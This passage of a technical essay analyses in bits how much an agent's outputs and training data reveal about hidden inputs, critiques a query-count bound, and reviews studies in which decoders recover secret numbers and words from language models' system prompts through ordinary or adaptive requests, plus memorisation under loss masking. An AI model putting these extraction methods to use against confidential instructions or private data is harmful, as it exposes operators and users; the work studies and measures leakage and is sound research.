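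Changing the question also splits the classes, because two records stay in the same class only if the agent treats them identically for every question the observer asks. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi, 2019) shows how this can defeat a defence that works well against repetition. Its example program takes a secret number and a public one, and its running time grows with the number of binary 1s in each. Without protection, the timings reveal how many 1s the secret contains, which makes ten classes. Bucketing reduces the possible running times to two, so an observer who doesn't know the public numbers sees only two classes. But a run's bucket depends on both numbers, so an observer who knows the public numbers gets a slightly different division of the secrets from each one, and can combine these divisions to separate seven classes.

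Observers can do better still if they choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Suppose the 1,024 records all have different dates, and the agent will only answer questions of the form "Is the record from before this date?" An observer who always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs ten questions to identify the record. An observer who must submit every question in advance needs 1,023, because only a cut-off between two neighbouring dates can tell those two records apart. Ten cut-offs chosen in advance divide the records into 11 groups and so reveal at most 3.46 bits. Each yes-or-no answer still reveals at most 1 bit when observers choose questions as they go, but they can avoid questions whose answers they can already predict.

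Choosing which questions to ask doesn't always help the observer. If the agent will only confirm or deny a particular record, as a login program does with passwords, finding the right one takes about 512 questions on average, in any order. The first question leaks 0.011 bits, but if only two records remain, the next question leaks a full bit. The leak per question depends heavily on what the observer has already learned. Boreale and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm for calculating the leakage from questions an attacker chooses, but consider its long-run behaviour very difficult to characterize.

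A real log of trajectories usually mixes these cases, so an operator has to group the trajectories by hidden input before adding up the leakage. If a log has a million yes-or-no answers about 10,000 independent records, with 100 answers for each, counting the answers gives a limit of a million bits. But if each record is one of 1,024 possibilities, the records together contain only 100,000 bits, which is the limit when the questions vary. If the agent answers the same question about a record all 100 times, without memory, the tally bound lowers the limit to about 66,600 bits. If the answers depend only on whether a record is from before 1950, the limit is 10,000 bits. These totals also limit what anyone can later extract from the actions, including by training a model on them.

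### How many questions does an observer need?

Bounds on the total can also be turned around to give the smallest number of questions that could possibly reveal a secret. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, do this for people who query a language model to find out something hidden, such as the instructions its developer gave it. They claim that anyone who wants an error rate of at most ε must make at least

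log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the largest number of bits that a single query can leak.

This formula can't be right in general. Suppose the secret is a single yes or no and the model always reveals it truthfully when asked. Each query leaks 1 bit, so for an error rate of 0.1% the formula gives log₂ 1,000, or about ten queries, but one query is enough to learn the secret without error.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, under which the queries must supply at least the secret's entropy minus the uncertainty that the permitted errors leave. They then show that this leftover uncertainty is at most log₂(1/ε) and conclude that the queries must supply at least log₂(1/ε) bits. This does not follow from the inequality. For ε = 1/1024, their bound would require 10 bits of information about a yes-or-no secret, which contains at most 1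 bit.

Noise makes extra queries necessary, but fewer than the formula predicts. For the date-reading agent that errs one time in ten, the formula gives 19 answers for an error rate of 0.1%, but ten answers are enough to reduce the error rate to 0.09%. The number of answers here grows in proportion to log₂(1/ε), at a rate that depends on the Chernoff information (0.737 bits) rather than the mutual information (0.531 bits).

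For very weak leaks the two quantities are nearly equal, so the formula is a reasonable rough estimate for an observer who fixes the number of questions in advance. For the agent that errs 49% of the time, it gives about 34,500 answers, while such an observer needs about 24,000. Even for leaks this weak, the formula's figure is far too high to be a minimum, because an observer who stops as soon as one answer has come up 173 more times than the other reaches the same accuracy after about 8,600 answers on average.

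Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a second bound, which holds up better. If the secret has K equally likely values, Fano's inequality says that an error rate of ε requires at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits. If no query can supply more than I bits, the number of queries N must satisfy

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

For 1,024 records, an error rate of 10% and reliable yes-or-no answers, this bound gives a minimum of eight questions. The true minimum is ten, because nine answers give at most an even chance of identifying the record. If the agent answers wrongly one time in ten, each answer supplies at most 0.531 bits, and the bound rises to 16 questions. If the hidden input is a single yes or no, the numerator is negative, so the bound is true but uninformative. When K is large enough that (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 exceeds log₂(1/ε), this bound also implies the original formula.

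The bound is guaranteed only if I is the largest leak per query under any belief the observer might come to hold. Kaneko and Baldwin define it as the largest leak under the observer's starting belief. That is enough if the observer submits all the queries in advance and the noise in each answer is independent. But an observer who chooses queries based on earlier answers can find ones that would have revealed almost nothing at the start and now reveal a great deal.

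For example, an agent might hold a file of 1,000 random binary digits, protected by one of 100 equally likely access codes. For each question that includes the right code, the agent reveals one requested digit. Otherwise it replies "wrong code". At the start, each question has a 1% chance of containing the right code and leaks about 0.09 bits. With this value of I and an error rate of 1%, the bound gives a minimum of nearly 11,000 questions. But an observer can find the code after at most 99 wrong attempts and then ask for the digits one by one, which takes at most 1,099 questions in all.

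Once the observer knows the code, each answer leaks a full bit. The most that any question can leak under any belief is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because there are three possible replies. Using this maximum as I, the bound requires 629 questions, which is correct. The proof then works for any strategy, because each reply leaks at most I bits under whatever belief the observer holds at that point, so by the chain rule N replies leak at most N × I bits.

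In Kaneko and Baldwin's measurements on seven language models, adaptive observers needed a number of queries almost exactly inversely proportional to the measured leak per query, with log-log slopes between −1.03 and −0.97. This supports dividing by I, as both of their bounds do, but does not support the disputed numerator log₂(1/ε).

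## How much do language models' outputs reveal in practice?

Nobody can write out the policy table of a language model that produces free text, so researchers estimate the model's leakage by training a second model, called a decoder, to predict the hidden input from the outputs. They choose hidden inputs, record what the language model writes for each, and train the decoder on the pairs. If the decoder can then predict inputs from outputs it has never seen, those outputs must contain information about the inputs.

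To get a figure in bits, researchers score the decoder by its cross-entropy. This is the average of log₂(1/q(x|a,c)) over many test cases, where q(x|a,c) is the probability that the decoder gave to the true input. The long-run average can't be lower than H(X|A,C), the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer. Subtracting the cross-entropy from the initial uncertainty therefore gives a lower bound on the leak:

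H(X|C) − cross-entropy ≤ I(X;A|C).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive this bound for the related problem of how much a language model's internal state reveals about grammar. They conclude that researchers should always use the best decoder they can train, because a better one brings the bound closer to the true value. According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), the bound is exact only if the decoder's probabilities are correct.

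An overconfident decoder can miss almost all of the leak. When the date-reading agent that errs one time in ten answers "yes", the record is early with probability 90%. A decoder that assigns this probability has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits and measures the full leak of 0.531 bits. A decoder that assigns 99% measures only 0.323 bits, and one that assigns 99.9% measures 0.002 bits. All three are right about the period 90% of the time, because accuracy depends only on which answer a decoder ranks first.

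A decoder's failure to recover a secret doesn't show that the output hides it. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, give an extreme case in which the output is a copy of an 8-bit secret, but the estimator gives every pair of secret and output the same score and so estimates the leak at 0 bits instead of 8. Encrypted messages are a more realistic case, since a reader who can't break the code extracts almost nothing from them, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues note in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). An operator who wants an upper limit on leakage therefore needs another method, such as counting the possible actions.

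An earlier line of work in computer security estimates the chance of guessing a secret correctly instead of the average number of bits revealed. The simplest method is to run the system many times and count how often each secret produces each output. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) explains why this fails for systems with many outputs. If an output never came up in the training runs, the method just guesses the secret that is most likely overall.

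Their tool also uses nearest-neighbour rules, which guess the secret that produced the most similar output seen so far. In one test with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, counting needed about 35,000 examples to give a precise estimate, and the nearest-neighbour rule needed 333. But it needed more examples than counting in a test they designed to mislead it. They recommend trying several estimators because none is guaranteed to be accurate on a limited sample. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) extends the approach to other reward functions.

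### Secret numbers

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, used decoders to test eight commercial language models. They put a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number in each model's system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the conversation, and told the model never to reveal it. They then made harmless requests, such as asking for 20 random two-digit numbers, a recipe or a quiz. When they asked for the secret directly, the models refused all 160 times.

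For each model and length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten responses to each of 18 requests. They trained separate decoders, mostly small language models, for each model and tested them on a tenth of the secrets. The decoders received only the text of the responses. The reported scores are for the best-performing combination of request, number of responses and decoder, which favours the attacker and probably slightly inflates the weaker results.

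A two-digit secret has an initial uncertainty of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Subtracting the decoder's cross-entropy, which Fairoze and colleagues call the *channel entropy*, from 6.64 gives the lower bound on the leak.

| Model | Digits recovered | Channel entropy (bits) | Leak is at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 | 6.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 | 4.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 | 3.70 |
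| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 | 1.43 |

A decoder can recover every secret from Opus and still extract only 4.58 of the 6.64 bits, because it can rank the right digit first without giving it a high probability. A channel entropy of 2.06 bits over two digits corresponds to a typical probability of 49% for each correct digit, and Grok 4's 5.21 bits corresponds to 16%. With ten possible digits, 16% can be enough to rank first. The accuracy and the entropy may also come from different decoders, since each is the best result on its own measure.

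For Opus, accuracy gives the better bound. If a decoder names all 100 test secrets correctly, its true success rate is very probably at least 97%. The unrounded version of Fano's inequality then implies a leak of at least about 6.2 bits.

Longer secrets were harder to recover. The decoders recovered 44% of four-digit secrets exactly from ordinary requests, for both Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fairoze and colleagues then tried an adaptive method, which first asks for 100 random four-digit numbers and guesses the secret's first digit from the list. It next asks for 100 numbers that start with that digit, guesses the second digit, and so on. Exact recovery rose to 82% for Opus but fell to 23% for Gemini. By Fano's inequality, an 82% success rate requires the replies to reveal at least 10.2 of the secret's 13.3 bits over the four requests.

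With eight-digit secrets, the decoder did best on Gemini, recovering 41% of the digits, compared with 10% for blind guessing. It always found Gemini's first digit but did much worse on later ones.

The scores for short secrets should be read with caution because the researchers split the sampled secrets at random between training and testing. There are only 100 two-digit numbers, so each appeared about eight times in the training data, and all 63 distinct numbers in the test set also appeared there. The decoder could therefore learn to recognize each number separately. Fairoze and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker can also try every possible value in advance. It fits the usual assumption that the observer knows every row of the policy table.

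But those scores don't show that a decoder can recognise a number that wasn't in its training data. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues kept ten two-digit numbers out of training. The decoders recovered 70% of those numbers' digits from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43% from Opus, 42% from GPT-5.4 and only 11% from Sonnet. Ten numbers give only a rough estimate, but the drop is large. The adaptive method used different numbers for training and testing, so its 82% for four-digit secrets does measure performance on unseen numbers.

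A decoder is fairly cheap to train and works against every user of the same model. Collecting the data for two-digit secrets cost about $3 to $520, depending on the model. The adaptive attack on four-digit secrets cost about $5,000 for Opus.

### What avoiding a number gives away

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to *suppression*, a model's tendency to avoid writing a number it has been told to protect. To measure suppression, they divide the rate at which the model writes the secret by the rate expected from chance, then subtract the result from 1. Opus scored 0.63, so it wrote the secret 37% as often as a random generator would.

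Suppose a model must keep the digit 7 secret and writes 100 digits that are random except that none is a 7. Each of the other digits should appear about 11 times, and the chance that any of them is missing is below one in 10,000. An observer can therefore be nearly certain that the secret is 7, so a model that never writes its secret can't meet the zero-leakage condition.

Several findings support this explanation. When the system prompt contained other numbers, the decoders recovered only the protected one. Gemini never wrote that number, and Opus wrote it two to 11 times less often than the other numbers. The wording of the instruction also mattered. The decoder recovered 64% of the digits from Opus under a long confidentiality policy, but 5%, no better than chance, under a brief request to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, but Gemini leaked about equally under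 every wording. The researchers had trained each decoder on only one wording, so a low score under another might mean that the decoder had learned a pattern that didn't apply there. But the suppression itself also nearly disappeared under the casual wordings.

Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, resisted the attack. For two-digit secrets, the decoders recovered 0.12 bits from Grok and 0.02 bits from GPT-5.4 nano. For longer secrets, the decoders never did better than chance on either model. The same two models also suppressed the secret least. Across all eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95. This correlation mostly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models, since Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 but suppressed less.

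Resistance here means that these decoders failed. More training data didn't help them, which Fairoze and colleagues take as a sign that there was nothing to find, but a different kind of decoder might still succeed. When they tested GPT-5.4 nano on two-digit numbers kept out of training, the channel entropy was between 10.65 and 11.52 bits, above the 6.64 bits of a uniform guess. Subtracting the channel entropy from 6.64 bits gives a bound below −4 bits, which shows only that the decoder gave high probability to wrong numbers. Even the resistant models leaked single digits, which the decoders recovered 99% of the time from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% of the time from GPT-5.4 nano.

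For longer secrets, Opus must also have changed how often it wrote other numbers that resemble the secret, such as those with the same first digit. The adaptive attack starts with a list of 100 four-digit numbers. A random secret has at most a 1% chance of being among the 100 numbers the model would otherwise have written, so a model that avoided only the secret would leave at least 99% of lists unchanged. Yet the decoder recovered 82% of the secrets from Opus, so it must have found the first digit at least 82% of the time.

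The secret also affects text that has nothing to do with numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave six of the models a one-digit secret and 178 requests from real users, then deleted every digit from the responses before the decoder saw them. A decoder that compared the meaning of the texts still recovered 61% of the secrets from Opus, which by Fano's inequality requires at least 1.1 bits of information about the secret. For GPT-5.4, the best decoder used response length and recovered 41%. When the researchers retrained the decoders on shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance. In the two-digit experiment, the decoders had found nothing in the answers to open-ended requests, so a decoder's failure doesn't prove that the text reveals nothing.

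Other papers report similar effects. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to do so, especially after long or related distractions. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept a model has to suppress remains easy to recover from its internal states, though less so than one it is allowed to mention. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore an answer it can see makes its reasoning depend more on that answer, even when it doesn't copy any of the wording.

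### Personal memories

Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether a model's ordinary writing reveals which facts about a user are in its context. They gave Opus random subsets of 15 facts about one invented user and had it do everyday tasks, such as writing an email to explain a change in productivity. For each fact, a decoder then predicted whether it had been in Opus's context.

The decoder classified the fact as seen in 63.8% of the cases where the model had seen it and 31.9% of those where it hadn't. If the two cases are equally common, each judgement carries about 0.075 bits. A language model that looked for explicit mentions classified the fact as seen in 8.2% and 2.4% of cases, which gives about 0.013 bits per judgement. For example, the trained decoder detected that Opus had seen a note about two books on adoption, although the email never mentioned them.

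This leak is far smaller than the one for secret numbers, and the experiment covers only one user and one model. But an assistant may write thousands of emails, and an observer can combine the evidence from all the emails that depend on the same fact.

### A secret word and a story

Readers can detect some leaks without any training. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 secret words included "violin", "patience" and "invoice". No story contained its secret word, but many came close. For "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

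A guesser, usually the same model that had written the stories, then saw two stories with different secret words and had to say which one was written with a given word. Llama 4 had the highest score, 79.3% against a chance level of 50%, followed closely by Opus and DeepSeek V3.2. When the guesser instead had to name the secret word within 20 attempts, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with Opus and 45 of 210 across all seven models.

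If the errors are equally common in both directions, the formula for an unreliable yes-or-no answer converts these scores into bits. Llama 4's score gives

1 − h(0.793) ≈ 0.26 bits

about which of the two stories has the word. This is a lower bound, because the guesser is only one possible reader. When Opus read DeepSeek's stories, it chose correctly 86.7% of the time, against 77.6% for DeepSeek itself. The better reader thus raised the measured leak from 0.23 bits to 0.43, although the stories were the same.

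Holtzman and West also told the models to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. GPT-5.4's score fell to 8.8%. An observer who has tried this out on words of their own can simply reverse the guesser's choice and be right 91.2% of the time, so the leak is

1 − h(0.088) ≈ 0.57 bits,

more than twice the figure for Llama 4's 79.3%. The instruction made GPT-5.4's stories look less like their secret words than unrelated stories did. In the same way, Opus hid the word "patience" by writing about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast.

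The effect of secrecy instructions on GPT-5.4 is easiest to see in one place:

| Instruction | Correct guesses | Leak is at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "Your word is X", with no mention of secrecy | 99% | 0.92 |
| don't mention the word or hint at it | 41.9% | 0.02 |
| avoid anything connected with the word | 8.8% | 0.57 |

The figure of 0.02 bits is probably too low. The guesser was always right about "entropy" and always wrong about "bracket", and averaging such results brings the score close to 50%. An observer who knew which guesses to reverse would learn more.

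Stronger instructions didn't always increase the leak. For Llama 4, the instruction to avoid all associations lowered the score to 26.7%, or 0.16 bits, and DeepSeek's score of 47.5% was no different from chance. The instruction also made the word much harder to name outright, which succeeded in only 2 of 210 trials. The stories leaked most when the models had no secrecy instruction, so suppression can't be the only cause. Holtzman and West suggest that a model has to pay attention to a word to avoid it, and that when several story ideas are about equally good, the word then determines which one the model picks.

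A missing theme can reveal a secret, much as a missing number can. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to avoid all associations with its secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse". For an observer who knows this habit, a story set elsewhere raises the chance that the word is "lighthouse" from one in 15 to one in four or five.

The scores for Llama 4, Opus, Sonnet, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 each rest on 420 trials, but Holtzman and West made these by pairing only 15 stories in every possible way. One unusual story affects 56 trials, so the exact scores are less certain than if the 420 trials were independent. They repeated the experiment with other sets of words. With randomly chosen nouns, Llama 4's score fell to 66.4% (0.08 bits), and the other above-chance scores also fell but stayed above 50%.

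### How much of the available room did the models use?

The ceilings from counting are far above anything these experiments measured. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 words for the stories and jokes.

| Output | Room in the format (bits) | Size of the hidden input (bits) | Measured leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| list of 20 two-digit numbers | 130 | 6.6 | at least 6.1 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, using up to ten responses |
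| four lists of 100 four-digit numbers, each after the first with one more digit fixed | about 3,300 | 13.3 | at least 10.2 from Opus |
| story of 450 words | about 7,500 | 1 (which of two stories has the word) | at least 0.26 from Llama 4 and 0.57 from GPT-5.4 when told to hide |
| joke of 12 words | about 200 | 1 | none detected |

The size of the secret limited how much the number lists revealed. The format had room for the whole secret many times over, and the decoders recovered most or all of it. The stories had even more room, but the guessers extracted less than one bit. The difference between Opus and DeepSeek as readers shows that part of this gap is due to the guessers.

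The short jokes could have carried about 200 bits, yet guessers scored between 46% and 55%. Holtzman and West explain that several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. Opus told a joke about scientists and atoms for 11 of the 15 words and one about a library for the other four. Longer jokes of about 450 words, which gave the models more choices, did leak the word for most models.

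Opus's choice between the two short jokes may still have depended on the word. If it did, the joke carried up to 0.84 bits about which of the 15 words it was. The guesser couldn't have found this, because it looked for a connection between the joke and the word, and neither joke has anything to do with cactuses or patience. With only one joke per word, we can't tell whether the choice depended on the word or was random.

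The evidence is better that the jokes revealed whether Opus had a secret word at all. Without one, it told the library joke all 15 times, so an observer who sees the atoms joke can infer that Opus probably had a secret word, or at least a different system prompt. If prompts with and without a secret word are equally common, these frequencies imply that a joke reveals about 0.53 bits on average about whether Opus had one.

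## How much can reach a model trained on the actions?

A developer who trains a model on an agent's answers is one more observer who runs calculations on what the agent did. Write W for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the training program reads only the contexts C and the actions A, and supplies its own random numbers for things like the order of the examples. Then W is something an observer computes from C and A, and the data-processing inequality gives

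I(X;W|C) ≤ I(X;A|C),

where X now stands for all the tool results behind the training set and A for all the actions in it. The learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the size of the model make no difference.

Maximal leakage satisfies the same inequality. If every action is a yes or a no that depends only on its own session's record, and the records are independent, then the trained model can at most double anyone's chance of guessing a particular record. For the lookup tool, that chance would rise from 1/1,024 to at most 2/1,024.

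The condition that training uses "only C and A" is easy to break. Training usually starts from an existing model that may have been trained on the same database, so the starting weights belong in C and the bound covers only what the new training adds. If the developer saves several versions and keeps the one that scores best on a test written from the tool results, that choice adds information beyond C and A, just as a grader does by discarding trajectories. Training on the agent's full probabilities instead of its choices also uses more than A.

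### Two budgets

A sequence of 50,000 yes-or-no decisions has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so the weights of a model trained on it can hold at most 50,000 bits about the tool results. That is 6,250 bytes, or about three pages of plain text. The records behind the decisions contain 500,000 bits if they are independent draws from the 1,024 possible records, so at least nine-tenths of that information can't reach the model.

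If all 50,000 questions are the same and the program shuffles the answers before training, the model can learn only how many were "yes", so the tally bound limits it to log₂ 50,001, or 15.6 bits. The model can store information about individual records only if the questions distinguish them, for example by naming a different letter each time.

If 50,000 written reports each reveal at most 100 bits on average about what the agent read, together they reveal at most 5 million bits, or 625 kB. The 100-bit limit on the average leak per report must be proven, and the limits can safely be added only if the agent makes its random choices independently in each session. Counting possible texts cannot establish the 100-bit limit, because it allows 3,322 bits for a report of 200 tokens.

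Both budgets must include everything the agent wrote after reading a tool result. A trajectory that ends in "yes" can carry more than one bit if the training text also contains a search query the agent based on an earlier result. An eight-word query can carry up to 145 bits, so one per trajectory would raise the first budget from 50,000 bits to 7.3 million.

### Do the actions or the weights set the limit?

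A model's size limits how much information it can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, about 14,000 parameters could store 50,000 bits, and about 1.4 million could store 5 million bits.

Developers often train only an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest adapter of the usual kind for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. The paper's method can train as few as one parameter, and its main example trains 13, each stored as 16 binary digits. That adapter can hold at most 13 × 16 = 208 bits of information, so there is no need to estimate its storage capacity.

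| What sets the limit | Bits |
|---|---|
| 13 trained parameters, 16 binary digits each | 208 |
| 50,000 yes-or-no decisions | 50,000 |
| 50,000 reports carrying 100 bits each | 5 million |
| smallest usual adapter, 3 million parameters at 3.6 bits | 11 million |
| 50,000 reports of 200 tokens, by counting possible texts | 166 million |
| full model of 7.6 billion parameters at 3.6 bits | 27 billion |

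For a fully trained model, the actions set the limit, even with the loosest count for the reports. The weights become the tighter limit only for very small adapters. The 3.6-bit figure is a rough guide because it comes from training models from scratch, and fine-tuning may use the available capacity differently. But the gap between 166 million and 27 billion leaves plenty of margin.

### Why masking breaks the bound

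Everything so far assumes that the developer has deleted the tool results from the training text. With loss masking they stay there, and the loss for a trajectory is

−Σₜ log p_W(aₜ | c, x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over action tokens only. The tool result x never appears as something to predict, but it does appear to the right of the bar. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, make the same point about masked input, which still affects both the model's predictions and the updates to its parameters.

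A model with ten weights shows how much this can matter. It reads the binary digits of a record's number as ten inputs, x₁ to x₁₀, each +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, and says "yes" with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀))).

All the weights start at zero. The agent whose answers it learns from says "yes" to every record, so the actions reveal nothing. Training on one trajectory then goes like this:

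1. The model reads the record. With all weights at zero, p is ½ whatever the record is.
2. The loss is −ln p, for the single token "yes". The record itself has no loss.
3. The gradient of this loss for weight j is −(1 − p)xⱼ, which is −½xⱼ here.
4. With a learning rate of 0.1, weight j moves from 0 to 0.05xⱼ.

Each weight is now +0.05 or −0.05, and the ten signs give the ten binary digits of the record's number. The weights therefore hold 10 bits about the tool result, even though the tool result had no loss and the action revealed 0 bits about it. If the developer had deleted the record, its digits would not have entered the multiplication, and the update would have been the same for every record.

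Larger training sets make this copy less exact. If the model takes one step on a batch of two records, each weight shows only whether the two digits were both 1, both 0 or different, which preserves 15 of the 20 bits. With 1,000 records in the batch, the weights preserve about 60 of the 10,000 bits. A real language model has billions of weights instead of ten, so it has far more room to store information from different records separately.

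The factor (1 − p) also shrinks the update as p approaches 1. When the model already outputs "yes" with a probability of 99.9%, the same step moves each weight by only 0.0001, which rounding can erase. Masked text therefore affects the weights mainly where the model still gets the actions wrong.

| Tool results in the training text | Loss covers | Does the actions' leakage limit the weights? |
|---|---|---|
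| deleted | actions | yes |
| kept but masked | actions | no |
| kept and trained on | actions and tool results | no |

When the tool results are masked or trained on, the remaining general limits are the uncertainty about the results and the storage capacity of the weights. Only training on the results directly rewards the model for predicting them.

### What do developers claim for masking?

*ReToolSQL*, which trains models to query databases, masks the returned rows to prevent memorisation and says that this also guards against leakage from the training databases to the test set. The argument is sound for the loss, since no term in it rewards predicting the rows. However, the reported accuracy scores come from databases that don't appear in training, so they can't show whether the model retained rows from the training databases.

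Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, train a model to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. They mask the interpreter's output so that the agent's own actions, rather than the environment's responses, drive the updates. This reason concerns what the model learns to do and leaves open what it remembers.

The two cases also differ in how much information there is to leak. The output of a fixed calculation in an agent's program adds none, because the code is an action and an observer with unlimited computing power could run it. A database row does add information, because nobody can work it out from the query.

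### The canary study

Canaries are invented secrets that researchers plant in training data to test later whether a model remembers them. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI used them to study how masked text affects memory. In their main text experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, to classify customers' questions to a bank. They planted 64 canaries among 10,003 training examples. Each canary gave an invented customer a four-digit reference code.

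The code was always part of the answer that the model had to learn to write. What varied was the masked input, which either showed the code or replaced it with "[redacted]". For the test, they hid the code in both cases and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. They report the result as *exposure*, a measure from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018):

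exposure = log₂ (number of candidates) − log₂ (rank of the true code).

A true code in first place scores 13.29, and one in the middle of the list scores 1, which is the median for blind guessing.

When the masked input showed the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after the model had trained on each canary 64 times. When the code was hidden, the median reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 repetitions. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, was trained to type longer codes from screenshots. Median exposure was 1.39 after 128 repetitions with the code visible, but reached the maximum of 14.29 after only four with the code blacked out.

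The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy the code from the input. When given a different code, the bank model wrote the new one every time, and the screenshot model did so in 91.2% of cases. This fits the factor (1 − p) in the ten-weight example, because a model that can copy the code soon predicts it correctly, leaving little error for training to correct.

When the screenshots disguised the code by showing each character in binary, exposure was higher than for plain codes and lower than for hidden ones up to 16 repetitions, then came close to the maximum. With four repetitions, reversing the order of the eight characters had little effect, moving each character four places along its alphabet raised median exposure to 3.05, and doing both raised it to 8.76. All these inputs determine the code completely, so a calculation in bits would give the same result for each. They differed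 in how hard it was for the model to work out the code from them.

These results complicate the choice between deleting tool results and masking them. Deletion limits what the weights can hold to what the actions reveal, but a model trained to write the code "2893" with nothing to copy it from has to memorise it. Masking removes that limit, but in these experiments it left almost no trace of the code in the weights. For yes-or-no answers, deletion is clearly safer, since there is only one bit to memorise. If reports quote names and numbers from what the agent read, deletion could make the model memorise more of them than masking would.

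Every canary's code appeared in the agent's answer as well as in the masked tool result, so the study doesn't test a secret that appears only in the masked result. A model would probably retain less of such a secret, since it never has to write it, but this needs to be tested because the ten-weight model stored a record that no answer mentioned.

The amounts also depend on training details unrelated to the secret. With a constant learning rate and eight repetitions of hidden codes, median exposure in the bank model was 3.68 for canaries placed early in training and 13.29 for those placed late. When the learning rate fell during training, the early canaries had the higher median, 8.76 compared with 1.32 for the late ones. Adding other canaries that appeared more often raised the median for canaries seen four times from 3.36 to 13.29. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore warn against treating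 low exposure under visible-code training as a general privacy guarantee.

### Dossiers and patient names

A model trained to copy a secret from its input can still memorize it. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract an applicant's email address, phone number and postal address from an invented dossier, with loss on the extracted details only. They then tested the models without the dossier, giving only the applicant's name and application number. The models showed little memory of the details at the point in training where their error on unseen examples was lowest. Memory rose with further training until the models had trained for about ten times as long, then levelled off.

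This seems to conflict with the finding that 128 repetitions left almost nothing. One possible reason is that these models were small (70 million to 1 billion parameters) and may have copied less reliably. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest a model that hasn't yet learned to copy might memorise even visible codes. The tests also differ, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how well various scores distinguish details the model trained on from details it didn't.

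The two studies' findings on difficulty are consistent where they overlap. In another test by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, the answer was a number calculated from six items in the dossier by an unstated rule. Models that could learn the rule stored almost nothing, while those that couldn't associated each number with the applicant's name. This suggests that, for a model trained on an agent's actions, the risky answers are those that depend on the tool result in ways the model can't yet reproduce.

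Stopping training early is weak protection for rare cases. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 examples with random four-digit answers into about 2,000 ordinary ones. Training continued because the model kept improving on the ordinary examples, and each further pass exposed it to the 20 random answers again. It had memorised them almost perfectly by the time its overall error was lowest. *The Secret Sharer* had already found that models memorise rare details while their error on new text is still falling.

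Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a secret found only in the input, in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They trained models on financial texts and German hospital records in which personal names appeared in the inputs but not in the training targets. They then gave a model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it continued with that name.

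The effect was small. For the financial texts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced 3,402 correct names before training and 3,601 after it, while the number of different names fell from 1,758 to 1,720. For discharge summaries, it produced one correct name before training and an average of 0.8 after it, over five training runs. If the training computed loss only on the targets, as the description of the set-up suggests, the masked names left little trace that this test could detect.

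But the trained model did become more confident about the names in the discharge summaries. Comparing it with the untrained model can't show why, because training on thousands of German hospital records also makes a model better at predicting names that aren't in them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues solve this problem by splitting the data in half and training one model on each half. Comparing these two models cancels out what both halves have in common. If the first model gives a patient's diagnosis a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 1/64, the difference of log₂ 16 = 4 bits must come from something found only in the first model's half or from chance differences between the two training runs.

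### Can a limit survive masking?

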